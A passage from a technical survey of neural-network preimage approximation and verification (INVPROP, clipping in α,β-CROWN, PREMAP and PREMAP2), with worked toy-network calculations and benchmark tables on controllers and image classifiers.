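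INVPROP chooses α and γ by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that raises g and returning them to their permitted ranges. Every α starts at 0.5 and every γ at 0.025. Machine-learning libraries can differentiate the formula automatically and run its operations in parallel on a graphics processor. Stopping the search early can make the bound looser but not invalid, because every permitted choice of α and γ gives a valid bound.

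### The toy network, round by round

The toy network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), with x between −2 and 2 and a target output range of [1, 1.02]. To find the lower bound on x, we set c = 1. The useful constraint is that the output is at least 1, so the folded last layer computes 1 − a₁ − a₂, which must be at most 0.

Both weights in this layer are −1, so ν̂ = γ for both hidden neurons. Their bounds are [−2, 2] and [−1, 3], which makes them unstable, and γ cannot be negative, so both use their upper edges. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.75, giving multipliers of 0.5γ and 0.75γ. The remaining coefficient of x is 1 − 1.25γ. The biases contribute 0.25γ and the triangles −1.75γ, and the bound is

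g(γ) = min over x in [−2, 2] of (1 − 1.25γ)x − 1.5γ.

When γ is below 0.8, the coefficient of x is positive, so the minimum is at x = −2 and g = −2 + γ. When γ is above 0.8, the minimum is at x = 2 and g = 2 − 4γ. So g is highest at γ = 0.8, where it equals −1.2. At γ = 0 the bound is −2, which is just the edge of the domain.

For the upper end, we minimize −x and use the constraint that the output is at most 1.02. The bound now uses the lower lines of both neurons, so α matters. With both slopes at their starting value of 0.5, the best γ is 1, which proves only that x ≤ 0.52. With both slopes at 1, the best γ is 0.5, which proves that x ≤ 0.01.

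These calculations give [−1.2, 0.01], the same interval as intersecting the forward bounds with the target. INVPROP also applies the output constraint to the hidden neurons. The first neuron's input is x, so its bounds shrink to [−1.2, 0.01], and the second's shrink to [−0.2, 1.01]. The triangles built on these bounds are much smaller than the original ones. Repeating the calculation, with each round using the bounds from the previous one, gives the following results.

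| Round | Bounds on x and the first neuron | Bounds on the second neuron | Length relative to the preimage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | [−2, 2] | [−1, 3] | 400 |
| 1 | [−1.2, 0.01] | [−0.2, 1.01] | 121 |
| 2 | [−0.0137, 0.01] | [0.9863, 1.01] | 2.37 |
| 3 | [−0.0041, 0.01] | [0.9959, 1.01] | 1.41 |
| 4 | [−0.0017, 0.01] | [0.9983, 1.01] | 1.17 |

The second round makes the biggest difference. The first neuron can now be on only when x is between 0 and 0.01, so the slope of its upper edge falls from 0.5 to about 0.008. The two upper edges add up to 0.843(x + 1.2), which reaches 1 only when x is at least −0.0137. From then on, the second neuron is always on and needs no relaxation.

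Later rounds tighten the interval more slowly. If the interval extends a distance s below zero, the next round reduces this distance to 0.01s/(0.02 + s), which is a little less than half of s. The lower end approaches zero but never reaches it, because the first neuron remains unstable. Splitting the domain at zero, as before, removes this problem immediately. Repeated tightening and input splitting therefore complement each other. Tightening discards most of the domain without creating extra subproblems, and splitting handles the remaining bends.

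### The order of the rounds and their cost

INVPROP starts with forward bounds on every neuron, which take little compute. It then works from the last hidden layer back to the input, optimizing the lower and upper limits of all the neurons in a layer in parallel and using the newest bounds available. In the toy network, one such pass would achieve as much as the first two rounds above, because the hidden neurons' new bounds are already available when the algorithm reaches x. The algorithm computes the half-spaces for the outer set last and repeats the pass until they stop improving. It then either returns the result or splits the domain.

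A single pass is rarely enough in larger networks, because each layer's bounds depend on all the others. For a controller simulated over ten time steps, which forms a 21-layer network, repeated passes reduced the outer set's volume by a factor of about 10,000.

The bounds on the hidden neurons depend on the domain and the target but not on the direction c. INVPROP can therefore tighten them once and reuse them for every half-space, so extra directions add relatively little work.

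The work for a full pass over a network with L layers grows with L², because bounding each layer requires carrying γ back from the output through the whole network. Kotha and colleagues contrast this with forward verification, where the work grows linearly if the verifier keeps its intermediate bounds fixed and optimizes only the output bounds. INVPROP also has to optimize separate values of α and γ for each bound on each neuron. For large networks, Kotha and colleagues suggest using the output constraint only on layers close to the output.

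### A classifier that should reject unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers often give confident answers about out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in their training data. One remedy is to add a "none of these" output and train it on artificial examples. An outer set can show that such a classifier rejects every input outside a known region, whereas tests can show this only for particular inputs.

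Kotha and colleagues tried this on a small classifier with two inputs. Its training data formed two clusters in the plane, one for each class, and the examples for its third output were random points far from both. The classifier accepts an input as familiar when the larger class score, y₀ or y₁, is at least as high as the rejection score, y₂. They computed the preimage of acceptance, counting only inputs accepted with at least 90% confidence.

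Taking the larger of two scores is not linear, so they added another ReLU layer to the network, using the identity

max(y₀, y₁) = ReLU(y₀ − y₁) + y₁.

The score y₁ also has to pass through this layer unchanged, but a ReLU would set a negative value to zero. They therefore subtract a known lower bound M on y₁ before the ReLU and add it back afterward. Since y₁ − M is never negative, the extra neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. Encoding y₁ as ReLU(y₁) − ReLU(−y₁) would also work but introduce two neurons that might be unstable.

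Kotha and colleagues compared INVPROP with the mixed-integer program, using 40 half-spaces in each case. The approximation ratios are estimates, because the team measured the volumes with a million random samples.

| Method | Input splitting | Approximation ratio | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | none | 1.47 | 1,562 |
| INVPROP | none | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| INVPROP | four parts | 1.14 | 12.0 |

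The integer program handles every ReLU exactly, so its ratio of 1.47 comes mostly from covering a non-convex preimage with one convex set. INVPROP's relaxations make its single set about three times as large, but it finishes 400 times faster. Splitting the square domain into quadrants lets INVPROP cover the preimage with four convex sets. Their union is tighter than the integer program's set and still takes less than 1% of the time to compute. The integer program would presumably have done better with four sets too, so the result shows the value of combining fast bounds with splitting, not an advantage of relaxations over exact encodings.

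The certificate covers only the chosen input domain, and this is an easy case because there are only two input dimensions. Kotha and colleagues present the result as a proof of concept.

### Assuming that a counterexample exists

An output constraint can also help with forward verification. In a robustness problem, the verifier checks whether any input in a small box around an example, such as a photograph, changes the classifier's answer. Verifiers commonly define a single number f(x) that is positive when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, then try to prove that f(x) > 0 everywhere in the box.

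Kotha and colleagues recast this as a preimage problem with the target f(x) ≤ 0. The photograph is robust if the preimage is empty. While the verifier tightens the bounds on each layer, it can assume that f(x) ≤ 0, and so consider only counterexamples. (The paper prints this constraint as f(x) ≥ 0 at one point. A verifier that used it in that form would ignore the very inputs it needs to find.)

If there are no counterexamples, the assumption can lead to a contradiction. Suppose we want to prove that the toy network's output stays below 1 when x is between −2 and −0.5. We assume the opposite, that the output is at least 1, and look for a lower limit on x. The first neuron is off and the second has an upper edge of (x + 2)/3, so the penalized objective is at least

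x + γ(1 − (x + 2)/3).

At γ = 3 this equals 1 for every x, so any counterexample must have x ≥ 1. But the domain ends at −0.5, so no counterexample exists. When the bounds are too loose to give a contradiction, they may still stabilize some neurons and make the rest of the proof easier.

Earlier methods, such as DeepSRGR (Yang and others, 2021), also used output constraints in this way but relied on linear-program solvers. Kotha and colleagues compared DeepSRGR with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that combines CROWN's bounds with splitting, and with α,β-CROWN extended by INVPROP. The comparison used four handwritten-digit classifiers with layers of 100 or 200 neurons, and 50 images for each classifier. Both versions of α,β-CROWN had five minutes per image. Yang and others did not report a time limit for DeepSRGR.

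| Network | DeepSRGR | α,β-CROWN | α,β-CROWN with INVPROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFN4 (100 neurons per layer) | 35 (781 s) | 45 (7.4 s) | 45 (6.4 s) |
| FFN5 (100 neurons per layer) | 31 (1,689 s) | 38 (6.7 s) | 39 (8.7 s) |
| FFN6 (200 neurons per layer) | 31 (6,178 s) | 29 (5.4 s) | 30 (1.0 s) |
| FFN7 (200 neurons per layer) | 36 (8,960 s) | 37 (3.2 s) | 40 (1.9 s) |

The table gives the number of images that each method proved robust, with the average time in brackets. INVPROP modestly raised the total for α,β-CROWN, from 149 to 154 out of 200. Most of the difference from DeepSRGR was already present with α,β-CROWN alone. The difference in speed is more striking, since DeepSRGR averaged between 13 minutes and two and a half hours per image. However, DeepSRGR proved one more image robust than INVPROP did on FFN6, which suggests that its slower linear programs sometimes give tighter bounds.

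The larger test came from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), an annual comparison of verifiers on shared problems. The network, a simplified version of YOLO that finds objects in images, has 167,000 neurons and 8,112 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved 348 of the 464 problems within seconds without tightening any hidden layer. Of the remaining 116, it proved 48 and ran out of time on 68. When Kotha and colleagues applied INVPROP to only the last two hidden layers, they proved 6 of those 68 and were faster on almost all the problems α,β-CROWN could already solve.

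YOLO suits the method because a counterexample must meet many conditions at once, and the verifier can impose them all together. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the network proposes many boxes around possible objects, and it passes if at least one box still identifies the right object with enough confidence. A counterexample must therefore make every box fail. In digit classification, a counterexample only needs one of the nine wrong digits to overtake the right one. Linear inequalities cannot express "at least one of these nine", and a single condition taken alone restricts the hidden layers much less.

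### Cheaper uses of the same constraint

These robustness results date from 2023, and verifiers have since become faster at using an output constraint. The obstacle was the time needed to tighten hidden layers during branch and bound, the standard procedure in which a verifier splits any problem that its bounds are too loose to settle. A hard problem can produce millions of subproblems, and hidden neurons outnumber outputs by several orders of magnitude, so optimizing every hidden neuron's bounds in every subproblem took more time than it saved. According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers therefore computed the hidden neurons' bounds once, at the start, and then optimized only the output's bounds.

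Zhou and colleagues instead reuse linear bounds that the verifier has already computed. Suppose bound propagation has shown that f(x) ≥ a·x + b on some box of inputs. Wherever a·x + b is positive, the property holds and the verifier has nothing left to prove. Any counterexample must satisfy a·x + b ≤ 0, so the verifier can discard the rest of the box. For each input k with aₖ > 0, this gives a new upper limit,

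xₖ ≤ (−b − Σ min(aⱼxⱼ))/aₖ,

where the sum covers the other inputs and each minimum is over the current box. If aₖ is negative, the same expression gives a lower limit. Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping, because it replaces the region that might contain counterexamples with the smallest box around it. The verifier then reevaluates its stored linear bounds for the hidden neurons over the smaller box. In one example, with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per subproblem, compared with 10 seconds for propagating all the bounds again.

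On the toy network, relaxed clipping is the calculation that turned the upper bound 1.25x + 2.5 and the requirement f(x) ≥ 1 into x ≥ −1.2. Repeating it with new triangle relaxations produces the same sequence of intervals as INVPROP, because each hidden neuron's input is an exact linear function of x. The methods differ in deeper networks because INVPROP adjusts the relaxations throughout the network for each neuron it bounds, while clipping leaves them unchanged and only shrinks the input box.

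A more precise version, complete clipping, keeps the slanted constraint instead of reducing it to a box. It minimizes a hidden neuron's linear lower bound over the part of the box where a·x + b ≤ 0. With one constraint, the dual has a single multiplier, which plays the same role as γ. The dual bound is piecewise linear in this multiplier, and its slope changes only where the coefficient of some input changes sign, so the algorithm can sort these points and find the best one directly. With several constraints, it optimizes one multiplier at a time. Zhou and colleagues compared this algorithm with the commercial solver Gurobi, which they limited to ten iterations. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds per round and their algorithm took 0.0028 seconds, with similar accuracy.

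They tested both versions on three sets of competition problems that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting the inputs. The first set concerns the stability of a neural controller, the second uses the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, and the third uses networks that perform tasks inside computer systems, such as looking up database entries.

| Problems | Subproblems, no clipping | Subproblems, complete clipping | Time, no clipping | Time, relaxed clipping | Time, complete clipping |
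|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller stability | 142.3 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 99 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 151 s | 169 s |
| Computer systems | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 1,194 s | 2,846 s |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the subproblems in the first set but saved only about a quarter of the time, because each remaining subproblem took longer. In the third set, it halved the number of subproblems but nearly doubled the time. Relaxed clipping was faster than no clipping in all three sets. Almost all of these problems were solvable without clipping, so the gain was mainly in speed. On a harder stability problem for a simulated drone, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days without clipping or with relaxed clipping alone, but it finished in 29 hours with complete clipping.

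Image classifiers have too many inputs for this kind of splitting, so verifiers split on whether particular neurons are on or off. Zhou and colleagues applied complete clipping there too, but took the constraints from those splits instead of from the output. On one set of 200 problems with color photographs, this raised the number proved from 119 to 126, or from 121 to 131 when combined with another bound-tightening technique.

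Clipping soon became part of the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN. Its team named clipping as the new component for 2025, when the tool placed first, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The tool placed first again in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. INVPROP has been available in α,β-CROWN since 2023, but the team did not list it among the core techniques for either competition. The rankings don't measure how much clipping contributed, because they depend on many components.

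Another competitor, CORA, comes closer to computing a preimage. It encloses the network's possible outputs in a zonotope, a polytope formed by adding line segments together, and uses the specification to enclose the unsafe inputs more and more tightly, a technique called specification-driven input refinement. CORA placed fourth in 2025 and sixth in 2026. By then the YOLO problems, which did not count toward the score in 2023, were part of the competition's regular track.

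### Where the method stops scaling

The YOLO experiment shows that output constraints can help with thousands of inputs, but it did not describe a preimage across a large domain. Each problem covered small changes to one image, and the answer was only whether a counterexample existed.

An outer set in many dimensions also needs a practical choice of half-spaces. Forty directions cover the plane at 9-degree intervals, but the number needed for equally fine coverage grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with boxes in high dimensions, since a box needs only two half-spaces per input, and to struggle with more complicated shapes, such as spheres. Even the tightest box can describe a preimage poorly. If the preimage is a thin diagonal strip across a square, the smallest box around it is the whole square.

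Splitting can fix this when there are few inputs, as it did for the two-input classifier. But the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and Kotha and colleagues acknowledge that their splitting strategy might not scale to higher dimensions. Splitting only where it makes the outer set much smaller is more practical, and PREMAP uses volume estimates to find those places.

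## PREMAP: splitting the input space to measure the unsafe share

PREMAP splits the input domain where a split seems likely to improve the approximation most, measured by volume. Volumes also help an engineer judge what share of the inputs leads to unsafe outputs, or at least whether that share is above or below some threshold. Ordinary verification does not give this information, because a verifier returns "unsafe" both for a controller that fails in one situation in a million and for one that fails in one in five.

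### Which claims an inner or outer set can prove

Zhang and colleagues state the question with an input region I, a target set O and a threshold p between 0 and 1. The property holds if

(volume of the preimage of O within I) / (volume of I) ≥ p.

This definition counts every input in the region as equally likely. If an inner set fills 20% of the region and an outer set fills 30%, the true share is between 20% and 30%. The inner set gives only a lower bound on the share, and the outer set gives only an upper bound.

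| Claim | Sufficient proof |
|---|---|
| At least p of the inputs reach the target | An inner set fills at least p of the region |
| Fewer than p of the inputs reach the target | An outer set fills less than p of the region |

A safety engineer usually wants to prove that the unsafe share is small. They can do this by finding either a small outer set for the unsafe outputs or a large inner set for the safe outputs. If an inner set shows that at least 99% of inputs give safe outputs, at most 1% can be unsafe.

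The choice often depends on which outputs are easier to describe. A classifier's correct outputs form a single target, but its wrong outputs need a separate target for each wrong label. Zhang and colleagues use inner sets for correct outputs in all their tests of quantitative properties.

### From linear bounds to polytopes

Suppose the target consists of K inequalities, each of the form c·y + d ≥ 0. For the i-th inequality, PREMAP adds a linear layer to the end of the network, so that the extended network computes

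gᵢ(x) = cᵢ·f(x) + dᵢ.

An input x reaches the target exactly when gᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i. Bound propagation over a subregion gives linear functions Lᵢ and Uᵢ such that Lᵢ(x) ≤ gᵢ(x) ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every x in the subregion.

The inputs in the subregion with every Lᵢ(x) ≥ 0 form an inner polytope, because they satisfy all the inequalities. The inputs with every Uᵢ(x) ≥ 0 form an outer polytope, because any input with a negative upper bound violates at least one inequality. INVPROP requires the user to choose the half-space directions in advance. PREMAP takes them from the bounds, so each polytope has at most K slanted faces besides the sides of the subregion, regardless of the number of input dimensions.

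PREMAP searches for the slopes α of the lower lines that give the largest inner polytope or the smallest outer one. Computing the polytope's exact volume at every step would take too long, so PREMAP estimates the volume by drawing N random points from the subregion and counting how many fall inside the polytope.

A count changes in jumps, which gives gradient methods nothing to follow. PREMAP replaces it with a smooth score. For an inner polytope, the score is

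(volume of the subregion / N) × Σⱼ σ(minᵢ Lᵢ(xⱼ)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). A point well inside the polytope contributes almost 1 to the sum and a point far outside contributes almost 0. PREMAP also replaces the minimum with a smooth approximation. For an outer polytope, it uses Uᵢ instead of Lᵢ and minimizes the score. Zhang and colleagues plot the outer polytope for the first parking lot before and after this optimization. The equations of its edges imply that the area fell from about 1.54 to 1.39, compared with 1 for the true preimage.

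### Choosing where to split

One polytope is rarely enough, so PREMAP refines the approximation as follows:

1. Compute a polytope for the whole domain.
2. For each subregion, estimate the volume gap between its polytope and the true preimage. The same random points serve for both, since running the network on a point shows whether it reaches the target.
3. Take the subregion with the largest gap, cut it in two and compute a new polytope for each half.
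4. Repeat from step 2 until the total volume reaches a chosen level or the number of splits reaches a limit.

The result is a disjoint union of polytopes, so their volumes can be added. The user can stop at any time and still have a valid inner or outer set. In the first version of the method, Zhang and colleagues found that splitting the subregion with the largest gap, rather than a random one, reduced the number of polytopes by 79% on average and the computing time by 76%.

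To choose which input to cut, PREMAP tries cutting each input's range at the midpoint, computes polytopes for both halves and keeps the cut with the best total. In the first version, this method needed 42% fewer polytopes than always cutting the longest side, but took longer on average (60 seconds against 46) because of the trial cuts.

That version compared cuts by the estimated volume of their polytopes, and this comparison often failed early on. An inner polytope can be empty at first and stay empty whichever input is cut, so every cut scores zero. The journal version instead uses the smooth score, which is also higher when a cut brings the polytope's faces closer to the sampled points. For the control tasks, the change roughly halved both the number of polytopes and the time.

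Splitting a subregion never makes the approximation worse if the slopes follow a fixed rule, because bounds over a smaller region are at least as tight. Optimizing the slopes removes this guarantee, since the score is only an estimate of volume and a gradient step can overshoot. Zhang and colleagues still optimize the slopes because doing so helps a lot in practice.

### One cut in the toy network

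The toy network ReLU(x) + ReLU(x + 1), with x between −2 and 2 and the target [1, 1.02], illustrates the effect of a single cut. Without a cut, the outer set is [−1.2, 0.01], which fills 30.25% of the domain.

The inner set is empty. The bounds guarantee that an input reaches the target only if its lower bound is at least 1, which requires x ≥ 0, and its upper bound is at most 1.02, which requires x ≤ −1.184. No input meets both conditions. The bounds show only that the share is between 0% and 30.25%, so it could be above or below 1%.

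As before, cutting at 0 shrinks the outer set to the true preimage, [0, 0.01]. The inner set is now the same interval, so the share is exactly 0.25%, which proves that it is below 1%.

Cutting at −1 would also have helped, but less. The output is always 0 to the left of −1. To the right, the second neuron is on but the first is still unstable, and the upper bound on the output is 5(x + 1)/3. The outer set would then be [−0.4, 0.01], or 10.25% of the domain.

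### Splitting on inputs or on neurons

The toy network's neurons switch on at these two cuts. PREMAP can make such cuts by splitting on a neuron instead of an input. It treats the neuron as on in one part and off in the other, so neither part needs a relaxation for that neuron. PREMAP picks a neuron that is on for about half of the sampled points. In the toy network, it picks the first neuron, which divides the domain evenly at 0, over the second, which divides it in a ratio of one to three.

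For a neuron in the first layer, the boundary between on and off can serve as a face of both polytopes. In deeper layers this boundary usually bends, so PREMAP has to replace it with linear bounds on the neuron's input. To be sound, an inner polytope can keep only inputs where the bounds prove the neuron's state, while an outer polytope must also keep inputs where the bounds leave the state undecided. After a split on a deeper neuron, an inner set can therefore lose volume and outer pieces may overlap.

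Assuming that a neuron is on or off also restricts the other neurons, but the first version of PREMAP did not use this information. The journal version adds a multiplier for each split neuron, which enforces the split just as γ enforces the output constraint in INVPROP. In a test on handwritten digits, where every pixel could change by up to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, this raised the share of the preimage covered by inner sets from 16.5% to 75.1%. The multipliers made almost no difference to outer sets, because their optimized values stayed close to zero.

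Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of split on three controllers. The cart-pole controller has four inputs and pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. The lunar lander controller has eight inputs and fires the lander's engines to land it gently. The Dubins rejoin controller also has eight inputs and steers an aircraft back into formation behind another. The table shows what each kind of split needed to produce an inner set covering at least 75% of the preimage in a narrow input region.

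| Controller | Polytopes, splitting inputs | Polytopes, splitting neurons | Time, splitting inputs | Time, splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3 | 106 | 4.2 s | 12.6 s |
| Lunar lander | 36 | 134 | 35.1 s | 14.2 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 2 | 226 | 3.6 s | 34.9 s |

Splitting on inputs needed far fewer polytopes than splitting on neurons because one input split can stabilize many neurons at once, while a neuron split is only guaranteed to stabilize one. Input splitting was slower for the lunar lander, where the time spent trying a split on every input outweighed the benefit.

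For images, splitting neurons works better than splitting inputs. A digit image has 784 inputs, so choosing each input split would take 784 trials, and halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds. Neuron splitting needs no such trials, and each split removes one source of error regardless of the number of inputs.

### Turning volumes into verdicts

Zhang and colleagues check whether at least a fraction p of the inputs reach the target by repeatedly refining an inner set. The algorithm returns "true" if the set's volume reaches p times the volume of the region. It returns "false" if every neuron is stable in every subregion and the volume is still too small, since the inner set is then the exact preimage. It returns "unknown" if it reaches the limit on splits first.

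With no limit, the algorithm always reaches an answer when it splits on neurons, because a network has finitely many of them. Splitting on inputs does not guarantee an answer, because a neuron's boundary is usually slanted and no finite number of cuts parallel to the axes can follow it exactly.

The rule for "false" takes a lot of computation because it requires the exact preimage, which can have many pieces. An outer set could often refute the claim much earlier. In the toy network, cutting at −1 leaves an outer set that fills 10.25% of the domain, which disproves the claim that at least 20% of inputs reach the target, even though one neuron is still unstable. PREMAP can compute outer sets, but Zhang and colleagues' algorithm does not use them in this way.

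### Exact sets with estimated volumes

An unlucky sample can lead PREMAP to choose poor slopes or splits, but its polytopes remain valid because the bounds hold for every input. A verdict about a share also depends on the polytopes' volume, which the two versions of the method treat differently.

In the first version, the algorithm estimates the volume after each split. When the estimate passes the threshold, the algorithm calculates the exact volume and returns "true" only if that passes too. The journal version returns "true" on the estimate alone. Its soundness proof still relies on the exact check, so the proof does not cover the algorithm as printed.

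The difference matters when the result is close to the threshold. With 10,000 uniformly drawn points and a true share of 90%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. PREMAP samples each subregion separately, which should reduce the error. But it checks the estimate after every split and stops the first time the estimate reaches the threshold, which favors estimates that are too high.

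Small shares are even harder to estimate. In the toy network, 10,000 random points would include about 25 from the preimage, with a standard deviation of 5, so the estimated share would typically be off by about a fifth of its true value.

With the exact check, an answer of "true" is a proof. Without it, every input inside the polytopes still provably reaches the target, but their total share is only an estimate. A confidence bound on the volume would turn that estimate into a statistical guarantee. The exact check is practical when there are only a few input dimensions, but not for images, because the work of computing a polytope's volume grows too fast with the number of dimensions.

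### Results on small networks and controllers

Zhang and colleagues first tested PREMAP on the parking-lot task, using a network with 20 hidden neurons. They set a target of at least 90% coverage for inner sets and an approximation ratio of at most 1.1 for outer sets. The table shows averages over the preimages of the four lots, with volumes relative to the true preimage.

| Method | Relative volume | Time |
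|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 3,175 s |
| PREMAP, outer set | 1.081 | 1.1 s |
| INVPROP, outer set | 1.059 | 0.8 s |
| PREMAP, inner set | 0.945 | 1.1 s |
| INVPROP, inner set | 0.909 | 2.4 s |

PREMAP used an average of 4 polytopes, compared with 13 for the exact preimage. INVPROP computed slightly tighter outer sets in less time, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to it using the output constraint to tighten the bounds on hidden layers. INVPROP cannot directly compute an inner set, so they ran it on the opposite of each output inequality and took the inputs outside all the resulting sets.

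For the nine small VerticalCAS networks, the first version of PREMAP computed inner sets for "clear of conflict" with an average of 12 polytopes, compared with 131 for the exact preimage. It took less than 20 seconds per network and averaged 11.3 seconds, which was 564 times faster than the exact method. The inner sets covered an average of 91% of the preimage, whereas the exact method covers all of it.

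Outer sets for the same advisory were even easier to compute. A single polytope took about a second and had an average ratio of 1.04. A preimage that one polytope fits so closely must be nearly convex, and it may fill most of the domain. Results for another advisory varied much more, and one network needed 191 polytopes and 108 seconds.

The exact method could not handle the three larger controllers. PREMAP reached its targets of 75% coverage for inner sets and a ratio of 1.25 for outer sets in every input region that Zhang and colleagues tried. These are the results for the largest regions.

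| Controller | Hidden neurons | Inner set | Outer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 2 × 64 | 66 polytopes, 31 s | 22 polytopes, 11 s |
| Lunar lander | 2 × 64 | 97 polytopes, 76 s | 90 polytopes, 72 s |
| Dubins rejoin | 2 × 256 | 677 polytopes, 590 s | 43 polytopes, 42 s |

Outer sets needed fewer polytopes partly because the sides of each subregion already bound them. If most of a subregion reaches the target, the subregion is a good outer set, whereas every point in an inner polytope must be proved to reach the target.

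Zhang and colleagues also compared these outer sets with those from a newer implementation of INVPROP. For Dubins rejoin, PREMAP reached a ratio of 1.23 with 13 polytopes in 9 seconds, while INVPROP reached a looser 1.88 with 205 polytopes in 361 seconds. For the cart-pole, INVPROP took 225 seconds and PREMAP took 6, but INVPROP's set was tighter (1.12 against 1.24), so the times are not directly comparable. The results suggest that with four or more inputs, choosing good splits matters more than tightening every layer. Zhang and colleagues propose combining the two techniques, which are compatible.

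### Results on images

The image tests used a digit classifier with six hidden layers of 100 neurons. The input region contained every image whose pixels each differed from those of one photograph by no more than a set limit, and the target was the correct label. Raising this limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the region's volume by (7/6)^784, or about 10^52. PREMAP needed 2 polytopes to cover the preimage at 0.06 and 40 to cover 75% of it at 0.07. At 0.09 it needed 563 polytopes and six minutes.

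In a second test, only a small patch of the image could change, but its pixels could take any value. The results depended heavily on the patch's position. For a 7 × 7 patch in a corner, 7 polytopes gave 86% coverage, while for a 4 × 4 patch in the center, 678 polytopes gave only 43%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that central pixels influence more neurons and so leave more of them unstable.

PREMAP can give useful information when a verifier gives none. With a limit of 0.04, α,β-CROWN ran for 267 seconds without deciding whether the classifier was robust. In 3 seconds, PREMAP found two polytopes that contained every point sampled from the region, for an estimated coverage of 100%. If the polytopes fill the region, the classifier is robust, but the estimate does not prove this because sampling could miss a small gap that contains a counterexample. Adversarial attacks search for such rare inputs,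 so a high share by volume is weak evidence of safety against an attacker.

### The verdicts on shares

Zhang and colleagues tested four claims that a network gives the correct output for at least a certain share of inputs.

| Task | Correct output | Required share | Share found | Polytopes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | First lot | 95% | 95.2% | 2 | 0.9 s |
| VerticalCAS | Clear of conflict | 90% | 90.8% | 6 | 5.6 s |
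| Cart-pole | Push left | 90% | 90.0% | 11 | 12.1 s |
| Lunar lander | Fire main engine | 90% | 90.0% | 120 | 429.5 s |

In the VerticalCAS scenario, the other aircraft is below the pilot's and descending, while the pilot's is level or climbing, so no advisory is needed. The first version of the method gives both this result and the parking result as exact volumes. The VerticalCAS volume proves that the network could issue an unnecessary advisory in at most 9.2% of these situations. The cart-pole and lunar-lander results appear only in the journal version, whose algorithm implies that they are estimates. If so, they are too close to the threshold to count as proofs.

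These figures don't measure the network's actual error rate, because PREMAP stopped as soon as it had covered enough of the region, and the inputs left over may be safe. If a network is correct on 99.9% of inputs and an inner set covers 90% of those, the resulting bound on the unsafe share is about 10%, which is 100 times the true value. Proving that failures are rare requires an inner set that covers almost all inputs or an outer set that tightly encloses the unsafe ones. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of polytopes rises steeply as coverage approaches 100% for networks with several output constraints, such as Dubins rejoin.

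### PREMAP2

Björklund and colleagues (2025) developed a successor, PREMAP2, mainly to handle convolutional networks, which are the usual type for images and have many more neurons to split. Three of their changes made the method faster.

To choose which neuron to split, PREMAP2 scores each one mainly on how much error its relaxation introduces and how strongly that error affects the output. PREMAP's criterion is how evenly a split divides the sampled points, which doesn't indicate how much the split will tighten the bounds. Björklund and colleagues tested many combinations of criteria and found that those measuring relaxation error were associated with faster progress, while relying on even division was associated with slower progress.

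It also avoids unnecessary calculations. An inner set can leave out a subregion if no sampled point in it reaches the target, and an outer set can include the whole subregion if every sampled point does. Both shortcuts are sound even if the sample is misleading, because leaving inputs out of an inner set or adding them to an outer set never invalidates it.

The third change carries the effect of each split back to earlier layers as well as forward to later ones. In an ablation study, which removes one component at a time, the new neuron scores helped most and the shortcuts also helped considerably. Tightening the layers this way had only a minor effect because the extra calculations used up much of the time it saved. Björklund and colleagues suggest turning it off for larger networks.

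PREMAP2 also improves the volume estimates. PREMAP draws one set of points at the start and divides it at every split, so after ten even splits of 10,000 points, a subregion has only about ten left. PREMAP2 draws new points when a subregion runs low. If too few random points land in the subregion, PREMAP2 starts from a point inside it, picks a random direction, moves to a random position along that line and repeats.

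PREMAP2 calculates confidence intervals for the volumes by bootstrapping, repeatedly resampling the existing points and recalculating the volume. With 2,000 points per subregion, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks. However, bootstrapping cannot reveal a region that the original sample missed. If every sampled point reaches the target, every resample gives 100% and the interval has zero width.

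Users can also weight inputs by how likely they are when measuring the share. Björklund and colleagues used this to test whether two small networks predicted a high income at similar rates for men and women, allowing a difference of up to 15 percentage points. In the smaller network, PREMAP2 split both hidden neurons and found the exact preimage, but the estimated shares still varied between runs. They averaged 69.5% for men and 58.4% for women, a difference within the limit. For the larger network, the average bounds were 66.9% to 68.5% for men and 51.1% to 53.2% for women. The difference could therefore be anywhere from 13.7 to 17.4 points, so these bounds don't show whether it is within the limit.

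Björklund and colleagues compared PREMAP and PREMAP2 on the controllers, using only neuron splits. PREMAP2 cut the average time for the outer set of Dubins rejoin from 221 seconds to 2. For the inner set of the cart-pole, PREMAP covered 27% of the preimage in ten minutes, while PREMAP2 covered 78% in 21 seconds. PREMAP2 did not reach 75% for the inner set of Dubins rejoin, covering 47% before time ran out.

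They also tested PREMAP2 on the two-input classifier that Kotha and colleagues had used to test INVPROP, which should reject unfamiliar inputs. PREMAP2 computed an outer set with a ratio of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds on a CPU, compared with 1.14 in 12 seconds for INVPROP on a GPU. In another 6.9 seconds, it computed an inner set, a region that the classifier provably accepts.

The largest test used color photographs of traffic signs, with a patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels that could take any colors. The two classifiers were a fully connected network with three layers of 300 neurons and a convolutional network. The comparison included ProbSpec, a 2025 method by Boetius and others that splits only on inputs. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each method reached a coverage of 90% or a ratio of 1.1 within ten minutes.

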